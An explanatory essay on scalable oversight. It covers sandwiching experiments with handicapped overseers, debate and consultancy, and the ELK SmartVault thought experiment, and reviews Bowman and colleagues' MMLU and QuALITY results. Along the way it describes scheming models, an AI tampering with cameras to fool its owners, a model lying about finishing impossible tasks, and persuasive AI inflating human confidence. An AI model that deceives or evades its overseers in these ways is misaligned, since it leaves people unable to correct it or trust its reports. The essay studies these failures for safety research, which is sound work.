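# Handicapped human overseers as stand-ins for people overseeing superhuman AI

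## Why would researchers handicap a human overseer on purpose?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. One method is to weaken the supervisor on purpose. Researchers ask a person to oversee an existing model on a task that the person lacks the expertise, time or information to do alone. They then compare what that person accepts with a reference answer the person never saw, either an expert's verdict or a known solution. The weakened overseer stands in for people in the target case, where AI systems surpass all human experts and unrestricted people still have to oversee them.

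Developers train today's language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they rated highly. Developers and customers then decide how far to trust the finished system, largely by looking at what it produces. Both steps assume that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. When raters can't, training rewards whatever seems good to them, so an error they reliably miss earns the same reward as a correct answer.

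People who can't spot a model's errors also can't measure how well they are overseeing it. Suppose a laboratory devises a method for helping people oversee a model that knows more medicine than any physician. To find out whether the method works, someone has to count the errors the overseers miss, and by assumption nobody can find them. High approval from the overseers could mean that the method works, or just as easily that the model has learned to sound right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite difficulty with present systems, which is that simpler supervision still works for most tasks, so an elaborate oversight method is more trouble than it is worth.

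### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed a way around both difficulties. Cotra worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. GPT-3 had been trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so she suspected it could advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook could. But a plain question did not bring out that knowledge, because GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, often in the manner of a random internet user. Someone had to get the good advice out of it, and a layperson who tried would know less about illness than the model did.

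Physicians, however, could still tell whether the layperson had succeeded, so the experiment brings them in only at the end. The setup is called sandwiching because the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The goal is to find a procedure that lets the weaker group reach the stronger group's judgments. Cotra sketched versions in other fields. In one, expert programmers first train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to train it to the same standard. In another, the model translates between English and French, and the overseers are fluent in one language and have only a dictionary for the other.

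She had in mind tasks she called fuzzy, such as advice, summaries, stories and explanations, where no formula can score the output. Go is not fuzzy, because its rules settle who won. The nearest existing work was a 2020 project in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on people's ratings of summaries of Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the posters' own. But when the researchers optimised too hard against the score learned from the ratings, the summaries became repetitive and offensive. Anyone could see this failure by reading a post and its summary. Sandwiching was meant to extend the work to tasks where the raters would not notice such failures.

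Cotra guessed that the weaker group might manage with some mixture of methods. Other models could explain technical terms or find and summarize the relevant papers. Many people could each take a small piece of the problem. The model being supervised could explain its reasoning more simply, and researchers could get better at training their raters and at separating sound judgments from noise.

She argued that this work is practice for supervising models more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, which people will eventually have to do. Overseeing a model that surpasses particular people in a particular respect is the closest rehearsal available. The work also lets failures surface while models are too weak to do catastrophic harm and researchers have time to study them. She was less sure that it would help with a model that behaves well in training only because it is in training,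 and considered this a real weakness of her list of projects.

### Who does what, and in which order

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties and ran the first experiment on it. The non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to judge the model's attempts. The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge the task requires, but it can't be relied on to use them as asked. The experts have everything they need to judge the work and try in good faith to do so.

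The model must therefore be more capable than the unaided non-experts but less capable than the experts. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. They call it misaligned on that task if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked. A model can thus be more capable than the non-experts even if the answers it gives by default fall well short of the experts'. The model has nothing to add if the non-experts are already as good as it is, and even clever supervision can't bring out an ability the model lacks.

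The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get the model to do the task properly, adjusting their approach as they go, until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then evaluate the resulting model for the first time, comparing it with one trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method based on the experts' evaluation and run the inner loop again. The outer loop ends when the researchers judge whether any method of that type is good enough and, if none is, how often such methods fail and how much harm the failures would do.

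The stopping rule matters because the target case has no outer loop, so overseers can rely only on their own conviction that an answer is right. A method that produces good answers but leaves people unable to recognize them is only half successful. The aim is therefore a method that lets non-experts get the inner loop right on the first attempt, on many tasks, without outside marking. Success with a method refined over many rounds on a single task is weaker evidence, because each round of marking gives the researchers information about that task that the overseers were not supposed to have.

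Experts may not contribute anything until the marking. Bowman and colleagues extend this ban to anything experts have already written, so in the medical example the overseers may not open a textbook. The overseers might begin by asking the model the same question in many different ways and keeping only the answers that stay the same and come with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. That would catch some errors, but not a popular medical myth that the model has learned so thoroughly that it repeats it however the question is worded.

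One early critic of the proposal thought this ban was its whole point and that many readers would miss that. He compared sandwiching to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs, the lawyer knows the law, and people have had centuries to perfect the arrangement, yet an owner who is also an expert in contracts will usually get a better contract. He gave an 80 percent chance that no method would solve the problem across domains without major conceptual progress. Someone replied that the owner might do just as well after a year of studying the relevant law, and that although this is impractical in ordinary life, a great deal of cheap machine assistance might come close to replacing it. Neither side had experimental evidence. The comparison does at least show that the difficulty is old and that a well-meaning adviser doesn't remove it.

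### Scoring the help

The usual way to express success is the gap recovered, the share of the distance between unaided overseer and expert that a method closes:

gap recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

In a made-up example, non-experts get 50 percent of questions right alone, experts get 90 percent, and non-experts with help get 70 percent. The method has recovered 20 of the 40 points between non-experts and experts, or half the gap. The share recovered is zero if the help makes no difference and negative if people do worse with it, which can happen when a model argues well for wrong answers.

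The measure has two weaknesses. When experts are barely better than non-experts, the denominator is small and trivial changes look large. A two-point gain is 5 percent of a 40-point gap but 20 percent of a 10-point gap. The formula also leaves out the model's own score, without which the share of the gap recovered means little. If the model alone scores 75 percent in the example above, an overseer who copied its every answer would recover 62.5 percent of the gap, more than the overseer who thought about the answers and reached 70 percent.

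Many experiments use questions that already have an answer key instead of having experts mark the answers. Bowman and colleagues did this themselves and describe it as a relaxation of the design. It makes experiments much cheaper, but nobody then measures the best performance an expert could have obtained from the model, so the top of the scale is partly a guess.

Debate is a protocol for helping an overseer in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Its supporters hope the system defending the right answer can show the judge where the other one goes wrong, even when the judge would never have found the flaw alone.

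Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it. Consultancy has no opponent, so the difference in the judge's performance between the two conditions estimates how much an opponent helps the judge.

In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to how people ordinarily use an assistant. If the system picks the answer it rates most likely to be correct, the judge hears a case for a wrong answer only when the system is mistaken.

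Debate suits sandwiching because a model assigned the wrong side is under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for it. Bowman and colleagues note that even a normally helpful model will then behave as a capable misaligned one might. This gives the overseer a harder and more realistic test without researchers having to build a deceptive model.

Earlier research on debate also proposed stand-ins, but for the AI system. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) proposed experiments in which people would play the debating machines, because the language models of the time could not argue well enough. Sandwiching instead uses a real model and handicaps the human overseer.

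### Three handicaps and one hope

Cotra's overseers lack expertise. Researchers don't have to create that handicap, but they need a model that is well ahead of laypeople in some demanding field, and experts to mark the results. A reply to her proposal suggested two handicaps that are easier to arrange. Researchers could recruit people who can do the task and give them too little time, or withhold some of the facts the task depends on. In both cases, the experimenter controls the size of the handicap, and similar people working without the restriction can supply the reference answer.

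The reply included the reservation that people ultimately want help supervising tasks for which they have not developed the right concepts, or which they could not understand after years of study. A programmer with five minutes to review a long piece of code is short of time but still understands basic concepts such as loops.

In August 2021, another researcher set out four criteria for a good sandwiching project, which are still useful for assessing the experiments that followed.

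- An aligned metric: some group of experts, or another source of truth, can establish whether the oversight succeeded. Medical advice qualifies because physicians largely agree on what good advice is. Moral advice mostly doesn't, since the experts disagree among themselves.
- A narrowly superhuman model, meaning one that can do better on the task than the people supervising it. Researchers can check this by training a copy directly on the aligned metric, though that may be expensive.
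- Headroom: simple baselines should fall well short of the best result that the reference answers allow, and the main cause should be a poor training signal and not a weak model. In the milder version a larger model would also do better, but a better signal would help a great deal at the same size. In the stronger version larger models gain nothing, or never come near the best result however large they grow. The author preferred the stronger version as more like the future situation, and placed the summarisation project in the milder one.
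- A plan of attack, which should be natural to the problem and as simple as possible.

These criteria differ from Cotra's original proposal in two ways. Cotra wanted tasks that are hard to score, whereas requiring a trustworthy metric favours questions with known answers. She also wanted procedures that would carry over between domains and need little extra human work for a model ten or a hundred times larger. The criteria's author was willing to start with methods known to stop scaling at some point, reasoning that researchers would still learn a lot, and admitted to having previously ranked these priorities the other way round. That was a sensible concession for a field with no results yet, but it means that success in such a project is not necessarily a reason to expect success with a much stronger model.

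The same author hoped that if researchers limit how long people may think or how much of the input they may see, the gap between those people and today's model will resemble the gap between unrestricted future humans and a fully superhuman model. One suggestion was to show people only snippets of a long document. For overseers without expertise, the stated hope was instead that their position resembles a future in which models have knowledge and concepts that no human has.

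The author expected the artificial restrictions to strain the analogy a bit. Experimenters can make the gap between person and model as wide as they like by tightening the time limit or shortening the snippet. But a person who has read one page of a contract knows what the missing pages would look like and could understand them immediately. Overseers of a superhuman system might not be able to understand the things it knows and they don't, even if the gap is the same size.

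## What do people lack when they oversee a model more capable than they are?

People overseeing a model that surpasses every expert could have every document in front of them and still lack a good deal.

Suppose a developer asks its current model to find out whether a new one is safe to release. After a month of research, the current model delivers a 300-page assessment based on 2,000 experiments. It estimates a 1 percent chance that the new model is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. One of the best researchers in the field has to decide whether to believe this estimate. The researcher has weeks to spend, able colleagues, good software and every published paper, and no experimenter has imposed a handicap. But the current model is better at this kind of research than anyone alive.

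In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine a plan that would put people in roughly this position. In the plan's later stages, AI agents do most of the research on making their successors safe, and people judge the results much as a funding body judges the results of its grants. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, the assessment could be convincing and disastrously wrong, because it depends on judgments that people can't reliably check.

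The reviewer may lack knowledge, time, access to what the model saw or did, reasoning ability, the concepts the model uses, resistance to persuasion, or an outside check on their own judgment. These seven deficits overlap, but more study or longer hours would fix some of them and help little with others.

### Knowledge, time and access

Suppose the 1 percent figure comes from a statistical method that is valid only under a condition the reviewer has never heard of. Every calculation on the page is right, so the reviewer approves. A colleague in statistics or a week with a textbook would fix this. Study helps less when the missing fact is something the model discovered last month, because no textbook covers it yet. The reviewer must then either repeat the research or learn the fact from the model under review.

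Overseers run out of time sooner. If it takes an hour to check one experiment properly, one reviewer needs fifty working weeks to check 2,000. The reviewer reads only a sample and misses an error in the rest. More hours or more reviewers would solve this, as long as the developer is willing to wait and the review is finished before the next assessment arrives.

Sharing out the reading makes connections between results harder to see, though. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a bigger body of evidence leaves more room for these hidden connections, and a reviewer who has read forty experiments can't see that all 2,000 rely on the same assumption. Missing a connection like that can change the final probability enormously. If five independent tests would each miss a scheming model one time in ten, all five would miss it one time in 100,000. But if the tests share a flaw that makes them all fail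 together, all five would miss it one time in ten.

Reviewers can also lack access to what the model did, because they see only what it wrote up. Failed runs that the model left out, or details of how it ran the others, might reverse the reviewer's verdict. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. A table of results wouldn't show the file name. Full logs would, but the reviewer would have to think to check for a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Models also misreport what they have done. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples.

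More access is the natural remedy, but a thought experiment from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows where it might stop working. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The system searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage people like. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look perfect.

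The owners can install more cameras, including cameras that watch the other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against a sophisticated enough plan. They also consider it dangerous in itself for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

### Arguments too hard to follow

A reviewer who has every log and every relevant fact may still be unable to hold the whole argument in mind. A step on page 240 might subtly contradict a condition on page 12, and only someone who could keep track of everything in between would notice.

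Software can verify a formal proof, and a team can check an argument that breaks into separate steps, but much of the assessment takes neither form. The reviewer has to judge, for instance, whether a test on a small, harmless model is evidence about a large one, and competent people will disagree about that. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise when people misjudge them systematically, so that a second opinion is likely to repeat the mistake. They also think that a solution to aligning very advanced AI may rest on arguments that people can't follow at all. More time would help a slow reviewer, but it's much less clear that it would help one who can't understand the work.

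### Concepts that don't translate

A reviewer who can't follow an argument usually still knows what the argument is about, but may not if the model represents the world in terms that no human uses. This is the central problem in ARC's report.

When the vault's footage can't be trusted, the obvious response is to ask the system what happened. If the system predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft because the thief will have tampered with the camera, its calculations must include the theft. The owners might therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple episodes where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

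Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's workings that corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, which ideally never happens in training. If the people who labelled the episodes made mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does.

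The difficulty of translation depends on how the predictor represents the world. Christiano and colleagues treat both the predictor and the person as using a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The person's network might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. These variables are unfamiliar to the person, but they don't prevent translation, because searching the points for the diamond gives the person's answer.

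Other mismatches would be worse. For example, an AI system might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which people could not recognise the system's workings as concepts of any kind.

For the reviewer, this might be a quantity that the current model calculates from the new model's internal activity and that has predicted misbehaviour in every past test. The quantity has no name and matches no concept the reviewer knows. The reviewer asks what it means and gets a clear explanation in ordinary English, but can't tell whether the explanation is accurate or only satisfying. If it is only satisfying, the reviewer approves the new model based on a measurement that nobody has understood.

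The reviewer might be able to learn the missing concept. Christiano and colleagues considered having AI assistants, which they assumed for the sake of argument were honest, speed up science until human understanding caught up. They objected that science might need much more effort than training to reach the same knowledge. Training keeps whatever improves a model's predictions, while science advances by steps that people understand, and there is no particular reason why both should take the same effort. For example, a model that could explain why a given protein folds the way it does might well take far more effort to train than a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

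"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having people adopt the machine's entire picture of the world. But the best picture for making predictions might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people couldn't use it to answer their original question.

All this is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can describe any coherent situation that defeats it, even an unlikely one, and they ran no experiment to find out how often real models differ this much from people. They thought a deep mismatch about physics, where people reason about solid objects and a machine reasons about atoms, was a useful illustration but not very likely. They also accepted that if people could see the machine's picture of the world, the right translation might become obvious within a few years. So study might remedy this deficit too, but the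 reviewer would first have to realise that a concept was missing, and the fluent explanation makes that harder.

### Persuasion and the missing check

People may also find the assessment more convincing than they should. Training on people's approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors cluster where reviewers are least likely to look. Bowkis and colleagues expect this even from a model with no intention to deceive. Models that aren't superhuman can also make people overconfident. In an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a lone AI advocate raised people's average confidence in their answers from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making the answers more accurate.

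More time probably wouldn't solve this, since the reviewer may spend it with the same advocate. Learning about familiar rhetorical tricks would protect the reviewer only against those tricks. A second system with an incentive to challenge the assessment seems more promising, which is the idea behind debate.

Experts usually get to correct mistakes like these when new evidence emerges. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. They abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905, but the delay did no lasting harm to physics. The reviewer may not get a second chance, because if the assessment is too optimistic, the developer could release a scheming model before anyone finds the error.

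Study would improve the reviewer's judgment but wouldn't show how good that judgment is. Tests on weaker models would help somewhat, but someone would have to judge whether the results apply to the new model, and that kind of judgment is already in doubt. The lack of a check is less serious for some tasks. For example, if the model had designed a battery, the reviewer could build one and measure it.

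### Limits that people bring with them

Reviewers would have some of these weaknesses whatever model they were overseeing. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) focus on these in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Training relies on human judgment at every stage, from curating data to auditing the finished system and supervising it at work, but they think researchers have done strikingly little to study how that judgment works. They argue that the cognitive and social sciences should play a major part in fixing this.

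They name five bottlenecks in human supervision. Two of them, limited attention and verification limited by expertise, are close to the reviewer's shortages of time and knowledge. A third is limited ability to reason about counterfactuals, which the reviewer needs to do to judge how the new model would have behaved had it not been under test. A persuasive model can exploit the other two, biased judgment and context-sensitive judgment.

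The remaining bottleneck, plural and contested values, has no counterpart among the seven deficits. Two reviewers could fully understand the assessment and still disagree about whether a 1 percent risk is acceptable, and no expert could mark either answer wrong.

Two of the researchers behind this argument, Geoffrey Irving and Marie Buhl, also worked with Bowkis, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation. The emphasis on people is still useful for designing experiments. Volunteers already have human attention spans and biases, so the experimenter only has to create the model's lead over them.

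### A gap in many abilities at once

Hiding a document from the overseer gives the model an advantage in only one respect. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind objected that research on debate between language models had relied mainly on this kind of gap. In the usual task, the debaters could read a passage and the judge saw only short quotations from it. The researchers expected superhuman AI to also surpass people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. The gap in an experiment should therefore ideally come from differences in several abilities.

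Handicapping overseers in one ability is a poor stand-in for overseeing a superhuman model, partly because people use their other abilities to compensate. Suppose a reviewer can't see the logs but otherwise matches the model. The reviewer notices that two figures don't fit together, asks for the number that would reconcile them, and finds the reply evasive. This takes sound reasoning and the ability to recognize evasion. A model that is also better at reasoning and persuasion might never report conflicting figures, or might explain the conflict away. An experiment with a single handicap can therefore make people look more resourceful than they would be when overseeing a superhuman model.

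The kind of gap between overseer and model seems to matter. When Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges, debate clearly beat unaided judging on tasks where the judges lacked the source text, but gave little or no advantage on most other tasks.

Narrow gaps do make failures easier to explain. If a judge with one handicap fails, the experimenter has a fair idea why, but if the model is ahead in every way, any of its advantages could be the cause. Broad gaps are also harder to create than they look, because the model's lead in an ability matters only if the task requires that ability. Carro and colleagues, who discuss the many-abilities argument in an appendix, chose debaters with a broad lead over their judges, but acknowledge that their questions were hard because the content was unfamiliar and didn't require long chains of reasoning. Much of the debaters' lead in reasoning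 may therefore have gone unused. They conclude that no current experiment fully reproduces the target case and that each way of creating the gap has limitations.

### What a stand-in has to share with the target case

An experiment with a handicapped overseer has to match the case of people overseeing superhuman AI in whatever determines whether the oversight method works, but it can differ in everything else. Christiano and colleagues apply the same standard when they invent a situation to test a training strategy. They fill in only the details that affect whether the strategy works, and leave out others, such as who is president.

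Whether a result from handicapped overseers carries over to superhuman AI depends on what the method needs the overseer to do. Debate, for example, needs an opponent who finds the flaw and a judge who recognises it when shown. A debate result carries over if both conditions would still hold with a superhuman model, which is better at arguing and whose overseer may be further behind.

In a hypothetical experiment, reviewers have one hour with a long paper, and debate raises their accuracy from 60 to 75 percent. The transcripts show that the opposing model kept directing them to places where the paper had counted the same sample twice, which the reviewers confirmed by looking at the page. That success should carry over to a superhuman model's assessment that contains a double-counted sample, because even a badly outmatched reviewer can check a count. There is no reason to expect it to carry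 over to an assessment whose flaw lies in a quantity people have no name for, because the reviewer would see nothing wrong even if the opponent pointed straight at the flaw.

Another experiment might produce the same 15-point gain because its judges sided with the more fluent debater, and the model happened to argue more fluently for the truth. That gain would disappear with a model that argued equally fluently for both sides, as a more capable model might well do.

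What a failure implies also depends on its cause. If reviewers with an hour did badly because they never finished reading the debate, reviewers with a month may do well. It's a worse sign if they finished early and believed a confident explanation they could have checked, because neither more time nor a better model removes that weakness.

An accuracy score alone can't separate these cases. Researchers can read the transcripts and ask judges what changed their minds. They can also remove the supposed cause, such as the page references in the debate, and see whether the gain disappears. Even a correctly identified cause may stop operating as models improve. Christiano and colleagues feared that any method that depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could break down very quickly, with little warning, once the systems can do so.

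## Is a non-expert a fair stand-in?

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested Cotra's original handicap, a lack of expertise, with exam questions that most people can't answer. They also ran a second test in which the overseers could understand the material but had too little time to read it.

### Ten people and an unreliable assistant

The exam questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions taken mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The reading questions came from QuALITY, which asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but the participants had five minutes for each question.

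The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anthropic had used people's ratings to train it to be helpful in conversation. Bowman and colleagues expected it to know a good deal about the exam subjects but to be poor at combining what it knew, so the person would still have something to contribute.

Surge AI, a company that supplies people to label data, recruited ten participants, five for each task. They first answered 100 questions using the assistant however they liked, then a different 100 without the assistant or the web. For each question they picked one of four answers and stated their confidence, from 25 percent (a guess) to 100 percent. They could press a reset button that cleared the conversation from the model's memory but not from their own screen, which let them ask the same question again and see whether the model repeated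 a confident claim.

Both sets of questions come with an answer key, so no experts marked the answers. The expert scores come from earlier publications, and neither quite fits the name. The MMLU score is the benchmark paper's estimate of how a committee of experts would do. The QuALITY score is the highest known score of a team of people reading without a time limit.

The table gives Bowman and colleagues' results. Accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident people or models were and how often they were right, so lower is better.

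| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model, plain question | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Model, after five solved examples | 61.9 | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
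| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

In the best-of-20 condition, the model reasoned through each question 20 times and gave the answer from the attempt that a separate scoring model rated highest. The weighted vote combines the participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones.

On individual scores, the assistant closed a little over half the gap between unassisted participants and experts: about 55 percent on MMLU, (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2), and about 63 percent on QuALITY, (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6). Copying the model's best-of-20 answer every time would have closed 26 percent of the gap on MMLU and 41 percent on QuALITY. The participants scored about 10 points higher than that on each task, so they were doing more than copying the model.

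These figures are rough. The share of the gap recovered on MMLU depends on a guess about how well experts would score. It would be 48 percent if they scored 95 percent, and 65 percent if they scored 85. With only 100 questions per condition, chance differences in the questions could also move an average by a few points. That can't explain gains of 18 and 28 points, but it makes the 10-point lead over the model less certain. Practice can't explain the gains either, because everyone worked with the assistant first, so any practice effect would have favoured the unaided condition.

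### Getting answers out of it

The participants' notes suggest where the extra 10 points came from. On MMLU, they learned to trust the assistant on isolated facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and specific facts before asking about the whole question, and one participant said this kept the assistant from suggesting a false answer early on. (Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that teams of people and AI do worse when the AI answers before the person has tried.) They also asked the assistant whether each of the four options was true or false, resetting it between options, and looked for contradictions. The average MMLU conversation had 11 turns and two resets.

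On QuALITY, participants asked the assistant for a quotation and looked it up in the story. When the assistant paraphrased, they searched the text for an unusual term it had used, such as "radium gun". The assistant was less useful for questions of interpretation, and it tended to make things up when asked for a story's message.

A reader with the story on screen can confirm a quotation without trusting the assistant, but the MMLU participants could check the assistant's answers only against its other answers and what they already knew. Cross-examining it couldn't expose an error it repeated every time. The assistant also tended to give way when participants corrected it. This helped when they had caught a real mistake, but the assistant also accepted their misunderstandings, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell which has happened.

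Some of this work may not need a person. Bowman and colleagues noticed that fairly simple, systematic questioning got the model to argue for the right answer more often than it chose that answer in the baseline conditions, and they suggest automating such questioning. If a script that asked four true-or-false questions with resets could score 75 percent, the 10-point lead would mostly reflect how badly the researchers had questioned the model when it worked alone, and would be weak evidence about human judgment.

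### Surer, and sometimes wrong

The assistant made people much more confident, as a lone AI advocate did in Carro and colleagues' later trial. Average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent on MMLU and from 38 to 75 percent on QuALITY. Participants had underrated themselves on QuALITY when working alone, so the added confidence cut their calibration error from 17 points to 7. They were already well calibrated on MMLU, and their error there doubled from 6 points to 12.

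The group results are more worrying. The weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 percent, on 84 MMLU questions, but it got about 16 of them wrong (81 percent accuracy). On QuALITY, it reached the same confidence on 89 questions and got about 11 wrong (88 percent accuracy).

The vote multiplies the participants' probabilities together, which treats their opinions as independent, but those who used the assistant had all consulted the same source. On MMLU, voting added almost 9 points when people worked alone and less than 3 when they had the assistant, as one would expect if the assistant led several of them into the same mistakes. On QuALITY, voting added about 1 point without the assistant and 9 with it, perhaps because different people had looked up different passages. Four people per task are too few to settle this.

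Bowman and colleagues expect that practice in judging one's own confidence would have improved these results. They may be right, but in their full design the non-experts stop once they are convinced they have succeeded, so the MMLU group would have stopped with nearly one in five of its most confident answers wrong.

### The two people left out

The human scores in the table come from eight of the ten participants. In the MMLU group, one person working alone scored 84 percent, while the other four averaged 57. In the QuALITY group, the corresponding scores were 89 and 49. Both high scorers also beat the model at its best. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design requires overseers who lack something the model can supply. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but from their dealings with the two, they thought one was very good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

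Including these two raises the unaided averages to about 63 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on QuALITY. The QuALITY average is still just below the model's plain score. The MMLU average is above the model's plain score of 57.2 percent and slightly above the 61.9 percent the model scored after seeing five solved examples, so the model stays ahead on MMLU only with the best-of-20 method.

Even without the trivia expert, people did about as well on MMLU as the model. The remaining four matched the model's plain score, and when they voted they scored 66.0 percent, against the model's best of 65.6. A modest intervention might have improved the model's score, but the 75 percent that people reached with its help includes their own knowledge. The simplest reading is that the people and the model were about equally good and knew different things. This helps them work well together, but people overseeing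 superhuman AI would have much less to contribute.

The exclusion distorts the gap recovered less. If the trivia expert had scored the same 84 percent with the assistant as without, the MMLU figure would be about 53 percent instead of 55. If the assistant had lowered the expert's score to the others' average of 75, the figure would be about 47. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the strongest participants makes it harder to notice people whom the assistant doesn't help. A developer who needed overseers would also put the two excluded participants in charge.

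### Learning whom to trust from the answer key

Bowman and colleagues give six reasons not to conclude that plain conversation would be good enough for overseeing more capable systems. One is the exclusion, and the most serious is that they showed participants the correct answer after every question.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could find out which strategies worked and would try more of them. This probably taught nobody much about the exam subjects, because the questions were so varied. Accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7 percent on average from the first half of the work to the second. But a participant who has seen from the answer key that the assistant's arithmetic was wrong several times has learned how far to trust it, perhaps within the first dozen questions. People overseeing superhuman AI would have to work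 that out without an answer key. The feedback may also have affected the confidence figures, since participants found out after each question whether their confidence had been justified. The researchers planned to let participants in later experiments practise on a different task instead.

Bowman and colleagues' other reasons concern the task and the model. Every question had four options and one undisputed answer, and nobody retrained the model on what the participants found. The participants got only what the model would say when asked directly. It may have held more information that could be brought out only with other incentives or by examining its internal workings. The participants also sometimes believed plausible falsehoods because they had so little to check them against, which rules the method out where mistakes have serious consequences. Multiple-choice questions with answers are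 common on the web, so the model's training had in effect covered this task. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most on tasks further from a model's training.

Despite these warnings, some people have read a lot into the experiment. One person later argued for optimism about AI alignment with reasoning like a proof by induction, in which each well-behaved generation of models can help people supervise the next, slightly more capable one. This person cited the 2022 experiment as a successful test of that step, in which weak humans helped by somewhat expert AI had supervised a stronger, misaligned model.

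The experiment contained no such step. It used one model, and the participants questioned the same assistant they were supposed to be checking. That assistant was misaligned only in the narrow sense that it did worse than it could have, and its developers had trained it to help. The participants decided what to believe but didn't change the model's behaviour, and they were wrong about a quarter of the time even though they saw the right answer after each question. The experiment is good evidence that people and a mostly honest model can do better together than either does alone. Reliable supervision would require a much lower error rate, and the induction would also require that errors don't build up from one generation to the next, which one round with one model can't test.

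### Questions that a search engine can't settle

When the MMLU participants worked alone, they had no web access, so the assistant partly served as a search engine. David Rein and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 with GPQA, a benchmark of several hundred multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. Their non-experts had, or were working towards, doctorates in other fields. They could use anything on the web except AI assistants, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average.

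Non-experts got 34 percent right, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Specialists in the relevant field got 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding clear mistakes they later recognised.

Nobody helped GPQA's non-experts, so the benchmark does not measure oversight. Their score and the experts' score, which are at least 30 points apart, give other researchers the bottom and top of a scale for measuring an oversight method. The non-experts scored low even though they were clever, had time, and could search most of what humanity has published. The information they needed was presumably available in pieces, but an outsider doesn't know which pieces a question requires or how they fit together. This makes them more like people overseeing superhuman AI than people who merely haven't memorised a fact would be. But the answer key for such hard questions is less certain, because when a quarter or more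 of specialists miss the answer, some of the questions may be faulty.

Other non-experts start with false beliefs about the subject. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had firm opinions. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The improvement was about 15 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and only about 5 for those with sceptical ones.

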